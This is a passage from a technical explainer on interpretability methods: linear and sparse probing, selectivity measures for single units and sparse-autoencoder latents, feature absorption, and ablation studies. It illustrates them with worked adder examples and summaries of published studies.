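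They also propose a quicker measure, the parallelism score, which needs no classifier. To compute it, we pair each condition in one group with one in the other and draw the vector between their average activations. The score is the mean cosine between these vectors, using the pairing that gives the highest mean. If we pair a = −1 with a = +1 at each value of b in the example above, the two vectors point along (1, r) and (1, −r). Their cosine is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), which equals the share of the margin that remains.

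### Accuracy over all labellings

Averaging the ordinary accuracies over all 35 divisions gives what Bernardi and colleagues call the shattering dimensionality. Comparing the accuracy for the label under study with this average shows whether the label stands out from the other divisions. If the layer separates every division, a high accuracy for one of them is evidence only that the layer keeps the conditions distinguishable.

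By Cover's formula, seven units are enough to separate every division of eight conditions in general position if the noise is small. The full adder's raw inputs have only three units, which can separate only seven of the 35 divisions: the three input bits, the carry-out and three variants of the carry-out with one input bit flipped. The best plane for each division still averages 88.6% accuracy across all 35.

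In the same paper, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was above 4. Probes of the second hidden layer averaged 96% accuracy across the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four. A researcher could therefore have probed for an arbitrary grouping, such as {1, 2, 4, 7} against the rest, and reported success. But only the two groupings the network had learned to output had cross-condition scores significantly above chance.

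### Both tests for the carry

In the full adder, a natural test is to train a probe for the carry-out on cases where the carry-in c is 0 and test it on cases where c is 1. When c is 0, the carry-out is on only if both a and b are on, so a probe on the raw inputs learns the threshold a + b > 1.5. When c is 1, either a or b is enough, so the probe gets two of the four cases wrong. A probe trained the same way on the hidden layer that counts the inputs finds the unit h₂ and makes no errors. Only the hidden layer passes the test, even though the carry-out is separable at both layers.

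In decimal addition, two digits below 5 never carry and two digits of 5 or more always do, so training on small digits and testing on large ones would leave only one label in each set if both operands were restricted. The researcher can restrict one operand instead, training a probe for the carry out of the units column on sums whose first units digit is 1 to 4 and testing it on sums where that digit is 6 to 9. The researcher can also train a probe for the carry out of the tens column on sums without a carry from the units and test it on sums with one. The table shows how a maximum-margin probe would perform on three noise-free layers.

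| Test | Ten units per digit | One unit per digit, holding its value | One unit equal to the carry tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large first digit | about 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Without to with a units carry | 90% | 90% | 100% |

In the first test, the units for 6 to 9 are never on during training, so a probe on the layer with ten units per digit learns no weights for them. A probe on a layer that holds the digits' values passes, because the rule x + y > 9.5 works for both small and large digits. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that the network has computed a carry.

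The second test better distinguishes digits from carries. The errors all fall on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, where the two digit layers score 0%, so the researcher should report those sums separately. But a layer that holds the whole sum as one number would also pass. The comparison with neighbouring thresholds described earlier can help rule that out.

For the test over all labellings, the researcher could use the units-digit pairs 1 + 8, 4 + 5, 6 + 3 and 9 + 0, which don't carry, and 1 + 9, 4 + 6, 6 + 4 and 9 + 1, which do. The other digits vary freely. Both groups have the same first digits and the same number of odd second digits.

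| Layer | Accuracy on the carry | Average over 35 labellings | Cross-condition score for the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units per digit | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| One unit equal to the carry | 100% | 63% | 100% |

The matching causes the 12.5% score. If the test leaves out 1 + 8 and 4 + 6, the digit 1 appears in training only with a carry and the digit 4 only without one, so the probe gets both held-out pairs wrong. A score below 50% in a matched design therefore needn't mean that the layer encodes the carry in reverse. In these eight pairs, the result digit also still matches the label, since it is always 9 without a carry and 0 with one. A second set should therefore use pairs with the same result digit, such as 3 + 1 and 8 + 6, which both give 4.

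### Truth probes and negation

Truth probes, which tell true statements from false ones, are a well-known example of this kind of failure. In Marks's experiment, a truth probe trained on statements that began with "Alice:" worked well on statements that began with "Bob:", but one trained on plain statements worked much less well on negated ones.

A plain statement that a city is in a country is true exactly when the two match, and a negated one is true exactly when they don't. Matching is therefore the exclusive-or of truth and negation, and it predicts truth perfectly in plain statements. This is the example worked out above, with *a* standing for truth and *b* = +1 for plain statements. A probe trained on plain statements scores 50% on negated ones if the layer encodes truth and matching equally strongly, and 0% if the layer encodes only matching.

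*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes how such directions form and suggests that matching comes first. False claims tend to occur together. In a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both reported as not having happened about twice as often as expected by chance. A model can therefore predict later text better if it tracks whether earlier claims were false. The paper's experiments used small transformers trained on sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Of these sequences, 99% were true. The transformers memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear truth direction appeared only after about 7,500.

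In these transformers, the vectors for a subject and its memorized attribute nearly cancel when the attention layer averages them, while a wrong attribute leaves a longer vector. Normalization then lets a linear probe read this difference in length. This mechanism detects whether the subject and attribute belong together, but it has no step that handles "not", so a model that represents the truth of negated statements would need further computation.

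The paper also tested Llama-3-8B on statements about which language a person speaks. A linear classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy at all middle and late layers. The false statements came from swapping in another language, with no negations, so this result can't distinguish truth from matching either. After two false statements, the model gave the correct language a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the mean difference between activations for true and false statements tended to raise that probability again, but adding a direction for matching could have had the same effect.

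### What to do when the probe fails

A probe that fails in a new condition may have the right direction and the wrong threshold. This happens with the full adder's raw inputs, where the carry-out probe is 50% accurate when c = 1 but has an AUROC of 1. The probe could not have learned from its training data that c shifts the threshold.

If AUROC falls too, the researcher should fit a second probe on data from the new condition. If the second probe also does badly on held-out examples, the variable may not be linearly readable there. If it does well, the layer encodes the variable in both conditions, and the first probe's direction mixed the variable with something else.

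A third probe, fitted on both conditions together, tests whether a single direction works for both. In the example with r = 1, a single direction does work. The pooled probe finds the unit that holds a, even though the probe trained at b = +1 is at chance when b = −1. If the pooled probe fails but the separate probes succeed, another label may fit the encoding better, as with the black and white discs in the Othello network.

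A pooled probe was trained on both conditions, so if it succeeds, it still needs to be tested on a third. A truth probe trained on plain and negated statements could be tested on statements joined by "or", and a carry probe trained on two- and three-digit numbers could be tested on four-digit ones.

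## Measuring how selective a single unit is

A probe combines all the units in a layer, so its score doesn't show whether any single unit tracks the carry. In the adder's hidden layer, h₂ equals the carry-out. To find such a unit in a real network, researchers measure unit selectivity, which is how differently one unit responds to the two classes. Control tasks measure something else, called probe selectivity. Researchers use several measures of unit selectivity, which can rank the same units in opposite orders.

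### The measures

Write μ₁ and μ₀ for a unit's average activation with and without a carry. The class-mean index is

(μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀).

It is 0 when the two averages are equal and 1 when the unit is active only for carries. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience to ask whether selective units matter more to a network than others, and found little sign that they do. Their networks had many classes, so they compared the class with the highest average, μₘₐₓ, with the average over all the other classes, μ₋ₘₐₓ:

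(μₘₐₓ − μ₋ₘₐₓ)/(μₘₐₓ + μ₋ₘₐₓ).

The measure d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, compares the gap between the averages with the spread within each class:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/√((σ₁² + σ₀²)/2),

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the unit's variances with and without a carry. AUROC needs no new definition, because the unit's activation can serve as the score.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the activation h reduces uncertainty about the label y:

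Σ p(h, y) log₂[p(h, y)/(p(h)p(y))],

summed over all combinations of h and y.

Another approach is to select the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and compute precision, the share of those inputs that belong to the class. Recall is the share of the class that is among the selected inputs. The strictest measure is the localist criterion, which requires every input in the class to activate the unit more strongly than every input outside it. This is linear separability for a single unit, with the direction fixed in advance.

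The table shows these measures for the carry-out in the adder's hidden layer, with all eight inputs equally likely. For precision and recall, the selected inputs are those for which the unit is on.

| Measure | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean index | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| d′ | 0.82 | infinite | 0.82 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Mutual information | 0.138 bits | 1 bit | 0.138 bits |
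| Precision | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Localist criterion | fails | passes | fails |

h₁ and h₃ are equally selective by d′, AUROC and mutual information. This is because flipping all three input bits turns a carry into a non-carry and exchanges the roles of h₁ and h₃, and these three measures treat the two classes alike. The class-mean index treats the classes differently, and it has its maximum of 1 for h₃, the same as for h₂, even though h₃ is on for only one of the four carries. A unit that is on for one carry in a thousand and for no non-carries also has an index of 1, but its AUROC is 0.5005.

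### What can distort a measure

The class-mean index also changes when a constant is added to a unit's output. Adding 1 to the output of h₃ raises its class averages from 0.25 and 0 to 1.25 and 1, and its index falls from 1.00 to 0.11. If the next layer subtracts the 1, the network computes the same function as before. The shift doesn't change the other measures in the table.

The index doesn't make sense when activations are negative. The networks that Morcos and colleagues studied used ReLU units, whose activations are never negative, so the index stayed between 0 and 1. Many language models use GELU, whose outputs can be slightly negative. If a unit averages 0.2 with a carry and −0.1 without one, its index is 0.3/0.1 = 3. If the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, the index is undefined because the denominator is zero.

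With more than two classes, the index is highest when a unit responds to just one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, so they repeated their analysis with mutual information. A unit with a lot of information can also score lower than one with less. If we treat the four values of s as four classes, h₃ has an index of 1, h₂ has 0.5 and h₁ has 0.2, but h₂ provides 1 bit about s and the other two provide 0.54 bits each.

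Mutual information is the only one of these measures that detects a unit whose activation is intermediate for one class and extreme for the other. Suppose a unit's activation is s, and the label is whether the three input bits are not all equal, which is true when s is 1 or 2. The activation determines the label, so their mutual information is the label's full entropy, 0.81 bits. Both classes have an average activation of 1.5, so the index and d′ are 0, and the AUROC is 0.5.

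However, mutual information is harder to estimate. Researchers usually sort continuous activations into bins, and an estimate from B bins and n examples is too high by about (B − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits on average. With 20 bins and 200 examples, a unit unrelated to the label appears to provide about 0.07 bits, half as much as h₁ really does.

Converting one measure into another is also risky. If both classes are Gaussian with the same variance, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For h₁ and h₃, which are either on or off, this formula gives 0.72 instead of the correct 0.625.

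### The best of ten thousand units

A researcher looking for a carry unit will naturally report the best one in the layer. This creates the same bias as reporting the best layer, but a larger one, because there are many more units than layers. For a unit unrelated to the label, the AUROC measured on n₁ carries and n₀ non-carries varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀)).

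With 100 examples per class, the standard deviation of a pure-noise unit's AUROC is 0.041. The highest of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 10,000 pure-noise units reaches an AUROC of about 0.66. This is higher than the AUROCs of h₁ and h₃, even though both units are related to the carry. With 1,000 examples per class, the best noise unit still reaches 0.55.

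The researcher can correct for this by choosing the unit on one part of the data and scoring it on another, where a noise unit scores 0.5 on average. If there are too few examples to split, the researcher can run a permutation test and pick the best unit again after each shuffle.

The two parts shouldn't share any pairs of units digits, just as a probe's training and test sets shouldn't. Suppose each of 10,000 units responds to each of the 100 pairs with a random but fixed strength. The best of these units would have an AUROC of about 0.72 for the carry out of the units column, even over a million sums, because the sums contain only 100 distinct pairs, 45 with a carry and 55 without. It would keep this score on new sums made from the same pairs.

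Splitting the data doesn't protect against confounds. A unit that only copies the units digit of one number has an AUROC of 0.83 for the carry on any sample of random sums. To detect this, the researcher can compute the AUROC separately for each value of that digit. The copying unit is constant within each group, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

### Supposed object detectors in image networks

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks contain "object detectors". They looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and counted the unit as a detector if raters gave more than 75% of those images the same label, such as "lamp". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared this method with others on 5,210 units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They used the 721,536 photographs that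 AlexNet classified correctly, with each photograph's class as its label instead of asking raters.

The measures gave very different results for the same units. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class-mean index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. No unit in any layer met the localist criterion.

One unit, fc6.1199, looked like a monarch butterfly detector because its index was 0.92 and 59 of its top 60 images showed monarchs. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs didn't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also object that the top 60 included only 5% of the monarchs. This is weaker evidence, because even a perfect detector's top 60 couldn't include more than 5% of them. A more serious problem is that precision among the top 60 ignores the other 95% of the monarchs. If the unit had ranked all the remaining images at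 random, its precision would still be 98%, but its AUROC would be only 0.52.

They therefore measured the share of a class's images that activated a unit more strongly than any image outside the class. The highest share for any unit was 8%, again for monarchs. This test is strict, since a single unusual photograph among 720,000 can sharply lower the score, but the results were similar when they allowed 5% of the selected images to come from other classes.

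Gale and colleagues' most informative measure is probably informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of images outside the class that fall below the threshold. Informedness is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect detector, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The best unit, which also responded to monarchs, had an informedness of 0.91, so its balanced accuracy was 95.5%. But they report that over 99% of the images above that unit's threshold were false alarms.

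Both results can hold because monarchs are rare, at about one image in 580. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other images are above the threshold. But 9% of 720,000 is about 65,000 images, compared with at most 1,241 monarchs. At most 98% of the images above the threshold are therefore false alarms, so the reported figure seems slightly too high. The unit is good at telling a monarch from a random other image, but anyone who treated each strong activation as a sign of a monarch would nearly always be wrong. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. This is fair if "detector" means a unit whose activation can be trusted by itself, but it doesn't mean that the units are unselective.

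Pictures of what a unit responds to are even less reliable than these numbers. Gale and colleagues showed people artificial images, each optimized to activate one unit. In the two hidden layers they tested this way, fewer than 5% of units had images in which at least 80% of people saw an object. Even for those units, the object rarely matched the class with the highest average activation. For one unit, people saw dogs, but the class was "monitor". Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that if a unit responds to random static, the optimization may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the unit most. They accept pictures as a source of ideas, but argue that researchers should turn those ideas into measurable, falsifiable predictions.

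### Sparse probing

A variable may also be spread over several units. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k units. Fitting one with k = 1 finds the best single unit, and increasing k shows how many units are needed to read the variable. For the adder's sum bit, the best probe on the hidden layer classifies 75% of the inputs correctly with one unit, 87.5% with two and 100% with all three.

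Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, fitted k-sparse probes for over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed units inside the transformer blocks, just after the step that applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. This step makes individual units more likely to correspond to features. In the residual stream, nothing singles out individual units, so there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with one of them.

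Choosing the units is difficult because a layer of 4,096 units has 11.4 billion possible sets of three. Quick methods rank units individually, either by the difference between their average activations in the two classes or by their mutual information with the variable. Another method fits a probe to the whole layer with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the units with the largest weights. Gurnee and colleagues added two slower methods. One refits the probe repeatedly and drops the units with the smallest weights each time. The other is an exact search that, for small k, can prove that no other set of the candidate units does better. After choosing units by any of these methods, they fitted a new logistic regression to those units and scored it on held-out data.

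Ranking units one at a time can miss a unit that is useful only in combination with others. In the earlier example of correlated noise, unit 2 would rank last, even though adding it to unit 1 makes the probe more accurate. The two slower methods could miss such a unit too, because Gurnee and colleagues saved time by first discarding units whose class averages differed little.

As their main score they used F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

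F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

For the carry, h₁ has an F1 of 0.73 and h₃ has an F1 of 0.40, so F1 ranks them in the opposite order from the class-mean index. F1 also needs a baseline, because answering "carry" for every input gives 0.67.

Precision and recall are more useful when reported separately. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that a unit represents something broader than the label, or several unrelated things, while low recall with high precision suggests something narrower. In the adder, h₁ is on whenever any input bit is on, which is broader than a carry, and h₃ is on only when all three bits are on, which is narrower.

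A near-perfect score can be misleading if the dataset leaves out most of what a unit responds to. Gurnee and colleagues looked for units that respond to two-word terms such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. For each of 21 terms, they found many units that were almost perfect on this test. But the same units also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a much larger body of text. Summing the activations of three such units separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase observed, presumably because the three units had few other phrases in common.

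In another case, a unit had an F1 above 0.95 for tokens in the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among randomly sampled tokens that they hardly affected the score. Similarly, a unit that looks like a carry unit on a dataset of sums might respond to many other things in ordinary text.

### Latents of sparse autoencoders

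Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers now look for selectivity in sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. From an activation x it computes a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then uses them to reconstruct x:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

In the basic version, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|, with each latent's direction in W_d fixed at length 1. As in sparse coding, the second term keeps most latents at zero. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one recognizable concept, and the measures for units can test this directly.

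*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran a set of standard tests, including sparse probing, on over 200 autoencoders. For each concept, the sparse probing test picks the latent whose average activation differs most between the two classes and fits a probe to that latent alone. The autoencoders ranked differently on this test than on the usual measure, how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. The Matryoshka design, for instance, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on sparse probing.

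In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested latents as classifiers on 113 yes-or-no datasets. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The original dataset was entirely in English, so its test split could not have revealed this failure.

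Other latents scored well for reasons unrelated to the concept. One distinguished text by a language model from text by people with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the model's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found this flaw in the dataset by examining the latent, but they also found it using an ordinary logistic probe. They also warn against training probes on many autoencoders and choosing the best by its test score, which is another case of the selection problem.

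### Latents that miss part of their class

A latent can also miss some members of its own class in the original dataset. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in *A is for Absorption* that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It responded to most such words but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. The researchers call this "feature absorption".

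The penalty on active latents can lead an autoencoder to use one latent for both a word and its first letter. The word "short" always starts with S, so a single latent that covers both reconstructs the activation as well as two separate latents would, and it incurs a smaller penalty.

The adder's hidden layer has the same structure, because h₃ is never on without h₂, and h₂ is never on without h₁. Suppose an autoencoder with three latents simply copied the three units. Its reconstruction would be perfect, and the latents would add up to 1.5 on average over the eight inputs. Now consider these three latents instead:

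- z₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), active only when s = 1, with direction (1, 0, 0)
- z₂ = √2 · ReLU(h₂ − h₃), active only when s = 2, with direction (1, 1, 0)/√2
- z₃ = √3 · h₃, active only when s = 3, with direction (1, 1, 1)/√3

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average total is only 1.12, so this version has a lower training loss than the copy. The best latent for the carry is now z₂. It has a class-mean index of 1 and a precision of 100%, but it misses the carry at s = 3, so its recall is 75% and its AUROC is 0.875. No latent in the autoencoder equals the carry exactly, even though a unit in the network does.

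Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders that allowed few active latents, and low precision and high recall in those that allowed many. None of these latents matched a linear probe on the original activations. A researcher who searched only the latents could therefore underestimate how well the layer encodes a variable.

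To measure absorption, they looked for words that the linear probe classified correctly but that the main latents for the letter missed completely. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and affected the model's spelling answer much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. This rate is probably too low because it leaves out words that several latents together absorb and words for which the main latent activates only weakly. Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure to cover both cases. *SAEBench* scores are still in use, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the absorption score as the fraction of a concept's cases that its main latent misses and other latents cover. By that definition, z₂ has an absorption score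 of 25%.

These tests all need a labelled concept, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without one. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages were not the cause, since people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples held out as a check.

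About 6% of the latents that looked clear from their examples missed at least half of the similar cases. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues first excluded latents that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in autoencoders with more latents. The method can still miss gaps, because the new passages imitate ones that already activate the latent. The "living room" latent would probably score well, since all its examples would be in English.

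## Whether selective units matter to the network

A unit's selectivity score depends only on the connections into the unit, so it is no evidence of what later layers do with the unit's activation. The damage from removing the unit depends on its outgoing connections. A high score still justifies predicting that a network without its carry unit will make mistakes on sums in which the carry affects the answer. Researchers began testing such predictions systematically on image classifiers in 2018, and their first results seemed to conflict.

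### Damage to overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer one trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They fixed one unit at a time at zero and measured how much the test loss changed. In the two larger networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, the outputs of one filter at every position in the image.

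If selective units mattered more, removing the units with the highest class-mean index would do the most damage. The rank correlation between index and damage was only 0.095 in the MNIST network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Using mutual information instead of the index gave similar results.

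Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and that studying highly selective units may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for the classes the network had to output, and they pointed out that selectivity for other features might behave differently. A carry is one of these other features if the network outputs digits. A 2018 study by Ukita provides some evidence of a difference. It found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

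### Damage to one class

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on a single class. If a network distinguishes 365 equally common classes, losing 23 points on one of them lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the drop for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Their version of AlexNet was trained to recognize 365 kinds of places, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

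Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage from removing a unit, just as picking the best of many units exaggerates selectivity. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit changed whether the network was right on a random 5% of them, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst class would still typically lose about 5 points. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions and took the worst class in the same way, which is a good check on this effect. Removing units did more damage than removing random directions.

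It is less clear whether selectivity predicts this damage. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom had worked on the original study, describe the correlation between selectivity and worst-class damage as significant but relatively weak. Its magnitude is about 0.22, so selectivity explains only about 5% of the variation in the units' damage ranks. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

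Selectivity was better at predicting which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on three copies of the network to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. On two other copies, the classifier was right for 38% of units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. A selectivity score is therefore more useful for choosing which inputs to test a unit on than for predicting how much the unit matters.

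The same applies to addition. Suppose a unit's only function is to pass a carry through the tens column when the tens digits add up to 9. Without this unit, the network would fail on every sum that needed it, but these make up only 4.5% of random sums.

### Copies and abnormal values

Removing a unit may not change a network's output if another unit carries the same signal. In the adder, the carry-out is h₂ and the sum bit is h₁ − h₂ + h₃, with both outputs rounded to 0 or 1. Setting h₂ to zero loses the carry. If the network also has an exact copy of h₂, and both outputs use the larger of the two, setting either one to zero changes neither output, but setting both to zero loses the carry again.

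| Unit removed | Class-mean index for the carry | Inputs with a wrong output, one carry unit | Inputs with a wrong output, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.14 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| h₂ | 1.00 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| h₃ | 1.00 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

In the version with two copies, removing the least selective unit does the most damage. A researcher who removed units one at a time would find a negative correlation between selectivity and damage, as in the CIFAR-10 network, even though the adder can't work without the carry.

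Training with dropout can encourage such copies because, as Morcos and colleagues point out, a signal copied to several units can survive when some of them are dropped. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to one layer of their network, the worst-class damage fell sharply for every unit in that layer. Redundancy also varies with how well a network generalizes. Morcos and colleagues compared the five networks that generalized best with the five that generalized worst, out of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. As they removed more units, the best five kept their accuracy longer.

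Removing several units at once can show effects that removing single units misses. In a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, selectivity didn't predict the damage from removing single units, but removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Zhou and colleagues chose units by how much removing them damaged performance on a class. Removing five of these units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This result doesn't show that choosing by selectivity would have picked the same units.

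The opposite error is to treat a unit as important when it has no information about the input. Suppose the adder has a fifth unit that always equals 1, whatever the input, and outputs a carry when the sum of h₂ and this unit exceeds 1.5. Setting the fifth unit to zero stops every carry, because the next layer relies on that constant. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raise this as a general objection to setting units to zero, since performance may drop because the unit is important or merely because its value is abnormal.

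Setting a unit to its average is usually safer, and for the constant unit it changes nothing. But the average of h₂ is 0.5, which h₂ never takes as a value. Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input. A patched h₂ is always 0 or 1. The combination of activations can still be abnormal, since patching a 1 into h₂ when s is 0 gives (0, 1, 0), which no input produces.

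Whether setting units to zero or to their averages does less damage depends on the network. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that using averages did more damage, probably because ReLU units are often at zero anyway. In language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two methods on groups of units chosen for particular tasks. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.80–0.98, and the paper's main findings held under both.

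### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit from a trained network tests whether that network relies on it. It can't show whether networks need selective units in the first place, because training might have found another solution. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average class-mean index).

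A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers trained 20 networks at each value of α, including an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |

Stronger penalties on selectivity eventually lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2 points.

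The penalty could lower the index without removing selectivity from the network, either by moving it from single units to combinations of units or by adding a constant to each unit's output. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of units and found that these also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. They also compared the networks with a similarity measure that ignores rotations and added constants, and the penalized networks still differed from the ordinary ones. The penalty therefore did more than move selectivity or add constants, though added constants could still explain part of the fall in the index.

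In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), selectivity rose steeply during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalized selectivity (α = −20) in the early and middle layers from the start, accuracy suffered throughout training. It hardly suffered if the penalty began after one to five epochs.

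They conclude that selective units play a crucial role at the beginning of training, perhaps as crude shortcuts that later layers use before the network has learned anything better. The penalty's size could also explain the result. With 1,000 classes, the classification loss starts at about 6.9, and at α = −20 each 0.1 of average selectivity adds 2 to the loss. A term that large could disrupt the first epoch whatever property it penalized. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also harmed training, which is consistent with both explanations. Testing a penalty of similar size on an unrelated property would help decide between the two explanations. With α = −1, the strength that had worked best on Tiny ImageNet, penalizing selectivity from the start made little difference.

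Their removal experiments don't depend on the penalty. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, though always less than removing units in random order. In the last group of layers, removing the selective units first did more damage throughout training than removing units in random order.

### Language models

In a large language model, the effect of one unit may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed units from the feed-forward blocks of a model with 250,880 such units and measured the change in loss on the model's written reasoning. The median effect of a single unit was 0.000024, smaller than the 0.0001 produced by disturbances the size of rounding errors. Scores from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.059 for single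 units, but 0.781 for groups of 100. This limits what an experiment like that of Morcos and colleagues could find in such a model, because even a perfect predictor of a unit's true effect would correlate with scores this noisy at only about √0.059, or 0.24.

Smaller groups can matter for narrow behaviours. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes nine units involved in plural endings, nine in choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven in copying from earlier text. Each group passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, at least on the prompts selected for closer study.

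Latents in a sparse autoencoder can also have specific but partial effects. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied latents in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, in a task where the model must choose between two names. On average, the correct name scored 3.71 higher than the other. Removing a latent lowered this lead by 0.67 when the correct name was the one the latent responds to, and had almost no effect otherwise. Even with 15 of the latents removed, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts, so the effect would have been missed by measuring accuracy alone.

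The fairest way to test whether selective units matter to the network is to remove them and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random units. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* found a large difference between the two in Llama-3.

This 2025 paper identified 5,228 units, 1.1% of those in the feed-forward blocks, as important for grammar. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% when disabling the same number of random units in each layer.

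The difference between removing selected units and removing random ones can shrink as more units are removed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located units involved in grammatical agreement and tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Removing the top 0.5% of units lowered performance by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Removing the top 5% lowered it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units. Because removing random units also caused a large drop, most of the 15.17% drop is not evidence that the selected units have a special role in grammar.

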